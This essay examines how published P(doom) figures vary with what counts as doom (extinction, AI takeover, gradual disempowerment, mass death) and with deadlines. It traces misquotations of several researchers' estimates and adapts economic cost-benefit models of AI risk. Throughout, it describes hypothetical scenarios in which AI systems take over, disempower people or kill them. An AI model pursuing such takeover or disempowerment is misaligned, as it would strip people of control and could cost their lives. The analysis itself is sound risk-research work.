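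Suppose companies replace their workers with AI because it is cheaper, and then their managers because it decides faster. Governments come to collect most of their taxes from automated firms, so they depend less on their citizens. People still vote, but officials follow AI advice that nobody can properly check. Every step may be legal and popular, and people may grow richer throughout.

A deadline is hard to apply to a gradual loss of human control. Two observers could agree on every fact and still disagree about when humans lost control. One might choose 2070, when governments stopped needing people's taxes, and the other 2120, when an election last changed an important policy. If a question asks whether humans will lose control by 2100, the first observer's date means yes and the second's means no.

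The cause is just as hard to specify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single agent causing a single defining event. A question about AI attacking or killing people therefore wouldn't count it. The 2023 collaboration used a looser test, which counted AI as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. D would easily pass that test and is excluded only because it involves neither extinction nor economic collapse.

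Such a loose test also counts more outcomes over longer periods. A sceptic with the alias Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike would involve it. He also doubted that an immortal AI would hurry to kill people when it could slowly sterilise them instead. Slow sterilisation would end in extinction without the burst of deaths that a five-year threshold requires.

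Some versions of gradual disempowerment become deadly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway in which AI takes over so much paid work that people can no longer afford basic necessities. A count of deaths with a late enough deadline might include this version, though not D.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A probability based on such a scenario is therefore conditional on that progress not being interrupted, for example by a war or strict regulation, even if the forecaster doesn't state this condition.

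The closest published figure in the 2023 survey is the probability of very low well-being without human intent, which covers misalignment, accidents and "other decentralized effects on society". The sceptics' median was 2.5% by 2100 and the concerned group's was 1%. These figures combine gradual disempowerment with quite different failures, and they include D only if it makes people miserable. Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanisation counts only extinction, so it doesn't supply the missing estimate.

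Several sceptics expected AI and humans to merge gradually, which didn't fit neatly into any of the survey's categories. Forecasters who expected this, or a comfortable version of D, could choose "other" or classify the outcome by how happy people would be. If they went by happiness, a future in which people were delighted with their lives but had no influence over them would count as the survey's best outcome.

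## One set of beliefs, many headline numbers

One person can truthfully report very different probabilities of doom without changing their mind about anything. Suppose an invented forecaster gives the six test outcomes these probabilities for the years up to 2100:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Everyone dies after an AI takeover | 5% |
| B. AIs take over, 70% die, the survivors never regain control | 4% |
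| C. Bloodless takeover, humans grow richer | 9% |
| D. Gradual and permanent loss of influence | 7% |
| E. An AI disaster kills 15%, humans keep control | 3% |
| F. An AI accident or attack kills thousands or costs over $100 billion | 22% |
| None of these | 50% |

Each future counts once, under the worst thing that happens in it. The 22% for F therefore covers futures that contain a serious accident or attack and nothing worse.

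The forecaster can now answer most of the questions that surveys and tournaments ask by adding up rows.

| Event | Outcomes counted | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A | 5% |
| Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment, if C and D aren't severe enough | A, B | 9% |
| More than 10% of people dead within five years | A, B, E | 12% |
| AI takeover | A, B, C | 18% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, if C and D count | A, B, C, D | 25% |
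| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | A, B, E, F | 34% |

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest. The 12% for mass death and the 18% for takeover share only A and B, so half of this forecaster's takeovers kill nobody, and a quarter of the mass deaths happen while humans keep control.

These sums assume that the deaths in A, B and E come within five years, that C and D involve no mass death or large-scale damage, that humanity doesn't go extinct without a takeover, and that D isn't a takeover. If the lost influence in D went to AIs with goals of their own, and the forecaster called that a takeover, the 18% would become 25%. If the deaths in B came at a steady rate over sixty years, just under a tenth of the population would die in each five-year period, and the 12% would fall to 8%.

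### Unlike events in one column

Public lists of P(doom) values put answers to all these questions side by side. In March 2023, a month before Paul Christiano published his detailed estimates, Scott Alexander listed him at 10 to 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, which is his total probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future and includes many outcomes that most people survive. Another public list uses the 50% from the newspaper headline.

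The list that includes Christiano's 46% also includes Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%, but the two figures measure different outcomes. Hinton's is for human extinction. Christiano's figure for most humans dying was 20%, the top of Hinton's range. Comparing only the listed figures would make Christiano seem at least twice as worried as Hinton.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people mean different things by doom and often give no time frame. It still describes the AI Impacts mean of 14.4% as an "extinction risk", although that question also covered disempowerment. It took some of its figures from other public lists, and figures copied this way can lose their definitions.

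PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, puts a similar warning at the top of its *List of p(doom) values*. It defines doom as "very bad outcomes", with examples ranging from extinction to social collapse after a cyberattack. Under that definition, the invented forecaster would probably report 28%, the sum of A to E, or 50% if F is bad enough to count.

The list then ranks people's estimates among the risks of familiar dangers, such as one trigger pull in Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumping. These comparisons help readers grasp the size of a probability, but they describe the chance that one willing person dies over a known period. Some people on the list meant the death of everyone, and others may have meant a loss of power that kills nobody.

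A definition can also disappear when somebody updates a page. A 2024 version of the PauseAI list had the note "Specifically means AI takeover" beside Vitalik Buterin's name, but the current version doesn't. The note affects how to read his 2025 figures, which were about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If he still meant takeover, and expected extinction to come only through one, then he thought at least three-quarters of takeovers would kill everyone by 2050. Ryan Greenblatt puts that share at about a quarter, over a much longer period. If Buterin had started using "doom" to mean extinction, his figures don't show how likely he thought a takeover was to kill everyone.

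*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, at 50%. Alexander had also given 50% for him, but with the caveat that it answered "a somewhat related question". Another list gives 10 to 90% and cites a post from August 2022. In that post, Karnofsky assumed that transformative AI would arrive very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen", meaning anyone below 10% or above 90%. The range excludes the probabilities of takeover he found unreasonable under that assumption, and is not a forecast. The 50% may just be its midpoint.

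Deadlines cause as much trouble as events. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a public chart, converts estimates into a risk per year so that people can compare them with industrial safety standards. It can't do this for the AI researchers' 10%, because their survey sets no date. (The chart draws on AI Impacts' fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 and came out in 2026 with 1,580 respondents, as well as on the 2023 one.) For an estimate p that covers n years, a steady yearly risk would be

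1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

Here is what that gives for three estimates that all tend to appear as "10%" or so:

| Forecaster | Event | Years | Estimate | Steady yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | all humans die | 10 | over 10% | over 1.05% |
| Hinton | human extinction | 30 | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
| Ord | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 | 10% | 0.11% |

Hubinger's yearly risk is about ten times Ord's, even though it covers a narrower event. Probably none of the three thinks the risk is the same every year. Ord tied most of his to the moment when something more intelligent than humanity appears. The conversion is useful only for showing that people who give the same percentage can be worried to very different degrees.

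### Amodei, Hinton and Hubinger in their own words

According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his P(doom) on stage in September 2025. Amodei answered "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He named no deadline and didn't mention anyone dying.

Reporters decided for themselves what event the number described. Axios explained P(doom) as the probability that things go wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a wide range of things, including badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems". Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all", but the article's web address gives 25% as the chance of job losses.

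Amodei's two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. The invented forecaster could match them by putting A to D under "badly", but then the 75% that goes "really, really well" would include E, in which more than a billion people die. Amodei presumably wasn't classifying outcomes that carefully. His 25% is best read as a serious chance of something terrible, not as a probability of extinction.

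Hinton was more specific, at least once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Guardian report that he saw a "10% to 20%" chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. Only the numbers are in quotation marks, so the description of the event may be the newspaper's. Axios repeated the extinction estimate in September 2026 but left out the three decades.

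PauseAI notes that Hinton "recently said 'Kinda 50-50' on good outcomes for humanity", after mentioning 10% earlier. These figures don't necessarily show a fivefold rise in alarm, because a future that isn't good can still have people in it. The invented forecaster, who sees a 50% chance of avoiding all six outcomes and a 5% chance of extinction, could truthfully say either "kinda 50-50" or "5%" without changing their beliefs. Hinton's two numbers might instead differ because he has given separate figures for his own impression and for his view after listening to others.

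Hubinger's statement is the clearest of the three, so it is a good test of how accurately the press repeats a clear statement. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI developers think the technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. In the reply, which TechSpot reprinted, Hubinger agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". GDN Online correctly reported the outcome, the probability and the time frame, along with his view that the risk from existing models was low. It also noted that he hadn't explained how AI might wipe people out.

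Other accounts changed one part or another within two days:

- The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has the right number and the right event, but no deadline.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, turned a figure above 10% into 10%. The summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger hadn't attached to his number.
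- Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which almost everyone who has ever given a P(doom) would accept.
- Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined two people. The 10% was Hubinger's and the date was Coxon's, though the article itself credits Hubinger with the figure.

The last change is the largest. At a steady rate, a 10% risk over ten years comes to about 4% by the end of 2030, so the headline figure is more than double the risk for those years. The added condition also matters, because someone who expects decent safeguards could read Maxwell's version and conclude that Hubinger put the risk far below 10%.

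All of these accounts kept the idea that everyone dies. It was the plainest part of the sentence, and Amodei's answer had no equivalent.

### Which outcomes people call doom

In December 2025 David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies global catastrophes, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The question was in the same set of online polls in which the median respondent gave mass loss of life and bloodless disempowerment a 15% chance each. His eleven scenarios, in rough order of badness, ranged from a catastrophe of extreme suffering and human extinction to a future in which everyone is much better off but inequality has grown.

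Twenty-one people answered, and about 80% of them didn't consider disempowerment to be doom, so the median overall P(doom) was 15%, the same as the median for mass loss of life. Someone who held the median views on both mass loss of life and disempowerment, and counted both as doom, would have said 30%.

The sample is only 21 people, all of whom chose to respond. Even if they had been chosen at random, 17 out of 21 would be compatible with anything from about 60% to 92% of the wider group. Only five to seven people answered the question about overall P(doom). Still, the result is a little surprising, because this forum's readers are more likely than most people to know the philosophers' definitions, under which losing access to the rest of the universe can count as a catastrophe by itself.

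The scale also prevented some people from giving their real view. It ranked a disaster that kills 10% of people but leaves humans in charge (closely resembling E) as worse than a bloodless takeover (closely resembling C). Under Bostrom's definition, C can be an existential catastrophe and E isn't one, but a respondent who chose C as the mildest case of doom automatically included E. Denkenberger had expected people to disagree about the order and asked them to explain their disagreement in the comments.

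One participant gave disempowerment without mass death a 60% chance, and mass death a much lower one. Counting disempowerment as doom would raise this person's headline number by up to 60 percentage points. Another participant thought the intermediate scenarios were hardly worth asking about, because people who are powerless and in the way "just end up dead". Someone who believes that will report nearly the same number whichever definition a survey uses.

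### Dropping the word

*Stop talking about p(doom)* calls the term "actively harmful", and dropping it would at least stop people from talking past each other.

Dropping the word "doom" doesn't help much if its replacement can also be defined in several ways. If the invented forecaster switched to "existential risk", the figure would be 25% if C and D destroy most of humanity's potential and 9% if they don't. Amadori and colleagues avoid P(doom) too, but they call one of their three schools of thought the "extinction doctrine" while openly including futures in which humanity survives under permanent subjugation, which readers who see only the name will miss. They defend the name on the grounds that extinction is the outcome this school predicts most often and that the other outcomes are of similar magnitude.

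Eliezer Yudkowsky would replace the number with a question about policy. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* gives his version, which asks for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction and accepts "nothing" as an answer. The question is attractive because people who disagree about probabilities sometimes agree about what to do, but the post concedes that it is harder to answer. Commenters asked whether it meant the policy of the United Nations, American regulators or the AI companies. They also pointed out that no policy prevents extinction for certain, so the answer still depends on what probability of extinction a person would accept.

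The question also covers only extinction. An answer that removed outcome A and changed nothing else would fully satisfy it, but the invented forecaster would still give a 45% chance to outcomes B to F.

### Naming the event

A less drastic remedy is to keep the numbers and state which outcome each one refers to. A table on the AI Impacts wiki does this by putting a description beside every estimate. It includes two estimates from Ord, 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity failing to both survive and stay in charge of its future if something more intelligent appears this century. A list with one number per person would have to omit one of these.

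Forecasters can do the same in a sentence. In a September 2026 post on X, the founder of 15.ai, a speech-synthesis website, gave less than 1% for "humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI", and said that this allowed for people stepping in as AI advances. The forecast includes an event, a cause, a deadline and an assumption. Christiano gave no numbers in his warning that month, which Axios quoted, but he separated losing control of AI from most people dying. He expects that "we will permanently lose control of it" if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, but says only that "most people could die" if that happens.

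Over a short period, the probabilities of losing control of AI and of human extinction can be very different. Amadori and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control was perhaps one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. He could give a high probability of loss of control within five years and a negligible probability of extinction in that time.

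An estimate should also state its conditions. The post about Yudkowsky suggests separating P(doom) if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from P(doom) all things considered. One commenter objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the first figure may greatly overstate the danger. Still, the two figures can differ widely. PauseAI lists the doom estimate of its founder, Joep Meindertsma, as 40%, with a note that the other 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". If a successful pause accounts for 50 of those 60 points, his probability of doom without one is 40 of the remaining 50 points, or 80%.

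The invented forecaster has the same choice. Suppose they think there's a 60% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2100, and that no takeover can happen without it. Their probability of takeover is 18% overall, but their probability of the same event is 30% (18% ÷ 0.6) if they assume somebody builds superintelligence.

*We made a map of the doom debate* describes a website that requires users to fill in these parts. Users pick an event, a time frame and a set of possible worlds, then estimate how likely the event is inside and outside that set. The answers combine the same way as in the identity for takeover and mass death.

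The invented forecaster gives an AI takeover an 18% chance. They put the chance that more than 10% of people die at 50% if there is a takeover and 3.7% if there isn't. The overall chance of that many deaths is then 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 3.7%, or about 12%, as shown in the table.

A forecast that clearly names one event can still leave out other bad outcomes. This forecaster could accurately say, "I think there's a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100," but many people would take that to mean a 95% chance that things turn out fine. In *p(doom)*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus tried to fix this with a second number. He uses P(doom) for extinction, which he finds hard to imagine, and "p(catastrophe)" for an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, which he thinks is much more likely.

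For the invented forecaster, the pair would be 5% and 12%. That is better than 5% alone, but it still leaves out C and D, which together are more likely than all the mass-casualty outcomes combined. Marcus writes in the same essay that "you can have catastrophe without mass death", but his second number doesn't include catastrophes of that kind.

### The case for a single number

Liron Shapira, the podcaster who debated Liam Robins, asks all his guests for their P(doom) and defends doing so. More than a third of them don't put the chance of imminent extinction between 10% and 90%. Some reject the question, and others give figures like 0.1%. He agrees that if everybody's answer fell within that range, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. He estimates that an answer gives only about one bit of information, which is whether the guest is inside the range, but finds that this often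 explains the guest's views on policy. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave over 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who gave under 0.1%.

Other defenders point out that the alternatives are often worse, since "I'm worried about AI" is at least as vague as "50%". One noted that many safety researchers seem cheerful in conversation and, if asked, will call the risk "high", the same word a climate scientist uses about climate change. Asking for a number reveals that some of them expect to die. Critics reply that people can hear when a sentence is vague, but two people who both say 40% believe they agree even if they mean different outcomes.

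The definition of doom can matter even when the only question is whether a forecast falls within Shapira's range. The invented forecaster's 5% for extinction is outside the range, but their 18% for takeover is inside it. The gap between Tegmark and Ball, however, seems unlikely to close under any of the usual definitions.

Aryeh Englander, whom Marcus quotes and who was writing a dissertation on such estimates, has a useful way to tell these cases apart. He says people care about P(doom) only "as it relates to specific decisions", so they should first work out what probability would change their decision. If they would decide the same way at anything from 10% to 90%, a rough figure in that range is enough. In Denkenberger's polls, which only a handful of people answered, the median respondent thought a P(doom) of 1% was already too high to develop human-level AI. All six of the invented forecaster's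 headline numbers exceed 1%, so someone with that threshold would reach the same decision using any of them.

With a threshold of 10% or 20%, the answer depends on how doom is defined. The threshold should also depend on the event. One participant would accept a P(doom) as high as 80%, mostly because they were thinking of mild disempowerment, in which AIs might help to end poverty and ageing. Applying that threshold to someone else's probability of extinction would be alarming.

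### A short set of probabilities

The remaining proposal is to publish several numbers. One suggestion on LessWrong was to divide doom by whether humans go extinct or stay on Earth, and by whether the future contains a lot of value or very little. Unlike the usual survey questions, this would distinguish a universe of happy machines from an empty one. The invented forecaster couldn't give probabilities for the four combinations, though, because A to F don't specify what the AIs do with the rest of the universe. Most real forecasters haven't specified this either.

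A set based on power and death is easier to complete. Suppose the forecaster publishes extinction at 5%, takeover at 18% and the death of more than a tenth of humanity at 12%. A reader still can't tell how many people survive a takeover. B could be anything from 0 to 7%, which puts C between 6% and 13%. Two more numbers settle it:

- extinction: 5%
- AI takeover: 18%
- more than 10% of people dead, given a takeover: 50%
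- more than 10% of people dead from any AI cause: 12%
- extinction or permanent disempowerment, counting bloodless cases: 25%.

Half of 18% is 9%, so B is 9 − 5, or 4%, and C is 18 − 9, or 9%. E is 12 − 9, or 3%, and D is 25 − 18, or 7%. Only F, which covers industrial accidents, is still missing, and finding it would require a sixth figure.

The five numbers fit in a short paragraph and would let a reader compare this forecaster with nearly everyone in the public lists. They are useful only if the forecaster uses the same deadline and assumptions for all five, and rounding will hide the smaller differences. A real forecaster who is unsure whether the probability of takeover is 12% or 25% can't learn much from subtracting 9 from 18.

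When a forecaster publishes several estimates, people can still quote just one. The newspaper headline reduced Christiano's three estimates to a single 50%. Hubinger gave only one number, and gave it carefully, but within two days it had been attributed to a different speaker and given an earlier date. Forecasters can make misquotation a little less likely by putting the event and the deadline in the same sentence as the percentage, so that anyone who copies the number has to cut them out deliberately.

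## Expected loss for people alive today

The outcomes that people call doom kill anywhere from nobody to everybody, so a probability of doom is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. *Present-generation accounting* measures the harm only by what happens to people who are alive now. In its simplest form it counts deaths:

expected deaths = population × the sum of (probability × share killed) over all outcomes.

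For the invented forecaster, with the population rounded to eight billion, that gives:

| Outcome | Probability | Share killed | Expected share killed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 5% | 400 million |
| B | 4% | 70% | 2.8% | 224 million |
| C and D | 16% | none | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3% | 15% | 0.45% | 36 million |
| F | 22% | thousands of people | almost 0 | about a thousand |
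| Total | | | 8.25% | 660 million |

Counting only extinction gives 400 million expected deaths and leaves out another 260 million in disasters that other people survive. Treating the 25% headline probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as the probability that everyone dies gives two billion, about three times the forecaster's own figure.

The 660 million expected deaths would all be among people alive today only if the disasters came soon. The forecast runs to 2100, and the average person has about 40 years left. If the disasters were equally likely in every year until 2100, on average roughly half of today's people would die of other causes first, and the expected toll among them would be closer to 330 million. The calculations below assume that the disasters come early.

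### What C and D cost the living

Outcomes C and D add no deaths, although the forecaster gives them a combined probability of 16%. Adding the survivors of B brings the chance that a randomly chosen person lives on without any say in humanity's future to 17.2%. People in this position lose security, freedom and political standing.

Security is the easiest of these to quantify, because a lack of it can be expressed as expected deaths. People in C live well only as long as the AIs allow it. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that the AIs would kill everyone, a person with 40 years left would have an 18% chance of dying that way. This risk alone would add about 130 million expected deaths.

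To measure the loss of freedom and political standing, researchers could use a method from health economics and ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest of it in better conditions. If someone with 40 years left would give up four of them to live in a world that humans still govern, they are treating disempowerment as a loss of 10% of a life. At that rate, the 17.2% would add the equivalent of 138 million deaths to the forecaster's 660 million. At 48% of a life, disempowerment would count for as much as all the deaths together. The loss could also be negative, if people were so much better off under AI rule that they preferred it.

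There seems to be no published survey that asks people how much of their lives they would give up to avoid living under AI rule, and guessing on their behalf is risky. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated their reluctance to give up time. Philosophers who imagine life under AI rule could likewise overestimate how much time people would give up to avoid it.

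*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner. It then applies this figure, without a separate estimate, to a scenario that the philosopher Leonard Dung defines as permanent disempowerment. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, but the same figure would also cover a takeover in which everybody lives. The figure is also low for extinction, at about $68,000 per person, whereas American government agencies value a life at over $10 million.

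### The value of a statistical life

The agencies' figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, not on what any particular person is worth. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the *value of a statistical life*. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work.

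Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Their argument doesn't depend on valuing future generations, so they think a democratic government could accept it.

They start from Ord's estimates of the chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. Since five of the world's nine billion people would die in such a catastrophe, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

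Shulman and Thornley then cost a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, at under $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- A 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives in expectation.
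- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs very cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

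The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's estimate is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they defend mainly by saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. They also treat Ord's 10% as a probability of five billion deaths, but it is a probability of existential catastrophe, and a takeover that kills no one can count as one. If half of Ord's 10% were survivable, the chance of dying per decade would fall from 1.03% to about 0.73%.

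That correction barely weakens the case for AI safety. The AI part of the package costs up to $10 billion, and on their most cautious assumptions it would pay for itself by cutting the risk of a mass-death catastrophe by one in 65,000. If half of the disasters it prevented would have killed no one, it would have to cut the total risk of disaster by twice as much, or about one in 32,000, and that calculation places no value on preventing the disasters without deaths.

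### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The value of a statistical life is a good guide to what people should pay to avoid small risks of death, but not large ones. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, but few people have that much. Economists therefore use models in which people can run out of money and each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

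The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. (A journal published a version in 2024.) In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing until

v(c) = g ÷ δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises, since they have more to lose and less use for more money.

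Jones took g to be 10%. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never switch it on. In the first case, how long they run it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
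| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones prefers values of γ above 1. With γ at 1, a promise of infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk below 100%, and he finds that implication unappealing.

His second model has a single risk, taken once, when people adopt the AI. They should accept it if it is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

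With γ at 2, the cutoff is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the cutoff for 10% growth rises to 29%. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) summarized the tradeoff as "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Longer lives can be weighed directly against the risk of extinction, and they don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

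This second model counts people alive today and, at a discount, people born later. His next paper leaves people born later out of its main calculation.

### How much is safety worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that somebody will build the AI and asked how much people should pay to make it safer. His benchmark was the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

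If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

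The full model gives much larger spending figures because it assumes that spending reduces risk more effectively. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead, this falls to 8.3%.

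Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. The average is therefore less informative than it looks, and the model is more useful for showing that large spending could be sensible than for setting a budget.

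### If some of the disasters are survivable

Both of Jones's papers define the bad outcome as everyone dying and give death a value of zero. The 2025 paper introduces the danger by citing the AI Impacts survey's medians of 5% and 10%, which also cover disempowerment. This mismatch does no harm in the paper because its baseline risk is only 1%, but a reader who put the survey's 5% into the model would treat every disempowered person as dead.

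*The Economics of p(doom)* defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but its welfare formula multiplies the value of each moment by the probability that humanity is still alive. The formula can therefore count a takeover that people survive only as a full loss or as no loss of life.

Jones's model can be adjusted in outline. Let k be the share of disasters that people survive, and r the survivors' welfare as a fraction of what it would have been otherwise. The risk, measured in equivalent deaths, is then

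δ × (1 − k × r).

The values for r come from the utility function in *The A.I. Dilemma*. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, welfare at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. Welfare is therefore 6 today, 5 if consumption halves, 6.5 if it doubles, and never more than 7. The next table gives the new solution to Jones's equation in each case, assuming that half of his 1% consists of bloodless takeovers.

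| Survivors' consumption | Welfare compared with today | Equivalent risk of death | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survivors (Jones's baseline) | 0% | 1% | 15.8% |
| Falls by 80% | 33% | 0.83% | 14% |
| Halves | 83% | 0.58% | 10% |
| Stays the same | 100% | 0.50% | 8.3% |
| Doubles | 108% | 0.46% | 7% |
| Grows without limit | 117% | 0.42% | 6% |

Whether people survive matters far more here than whether they are somewhat richer or poorer. Only severe poverty is nearly as bad as death, and even limitless wealth for survivors would weaken the case for spending only a little, because half of the disasters still kill everyone. None of the rows includes lost freedom. A person who would accept a one-in-six chance of death to escape AI rule is treating it as a loss of one unit of welfare, the same as losing half their consumption.

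A gamble on growth is also more acceptable if people would survive some of the disasters. If half of all disasters are takeovers that kill no one but halve people's consumption, lowering their welfare by a sixth (as in the third row), Jones's cutoff rises from 4.9% to about 8%, and the cutoff with better medicine rises from 29% to about 41%. These cutoffs are probabilities of any disaster, so the corresponding probabilities of extinction are half as large.

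It is hard to say which row is most realistic. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a lone AI with a long-term interest in human output behaves like a rational autocrat, taking part of what people make but leaving them enough reason to keep producing. An AI with no such interest would have to pay in advance for goods that people could otherwise refuse to make. Humans do worse in each successive case, which suggests that the poorer rows are more realistic. Outcome C falls in the richer rows by definition.

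### Bostrom's surgery

In a 2026 working paper, Nick Bostrom takes the trade-off between AI risk and better medicine much further. He asks when humanity should build superintelligence if only people alive today count. He compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

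His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

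A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula says to launch at once if the risk is 5%, to wait eight months if it is 20%, and to wait about nine years if it is 50%. In every case where waiting helps, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. By then, another year of research would save fewer expected life-years than ordinary deaths would cost.

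In later versions of the model, discounting the future usually favours waiting, but it favours speed if life after the launch is much better than life now. Aversion to gambling with one's life favours caution. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once people have the finished system to study, so he often finds it best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He stresses that no policy follows from this alone, because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects, or never end.

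He uses P(doom) to mean the probability that AI causes human extinction, though a footnote allows it to be read more broadly as the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. He adds that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be even higher than 97%, perhaps 100%, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

That last step also depends on how long the survivors live. If a takeover were certain and killed half of humanity, the average share Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill, the survivors would need more than 80 years of life each to bring the overall average above 40. To live that long, they would have to receive at least some of the new medicine from the AIs that had taken over.

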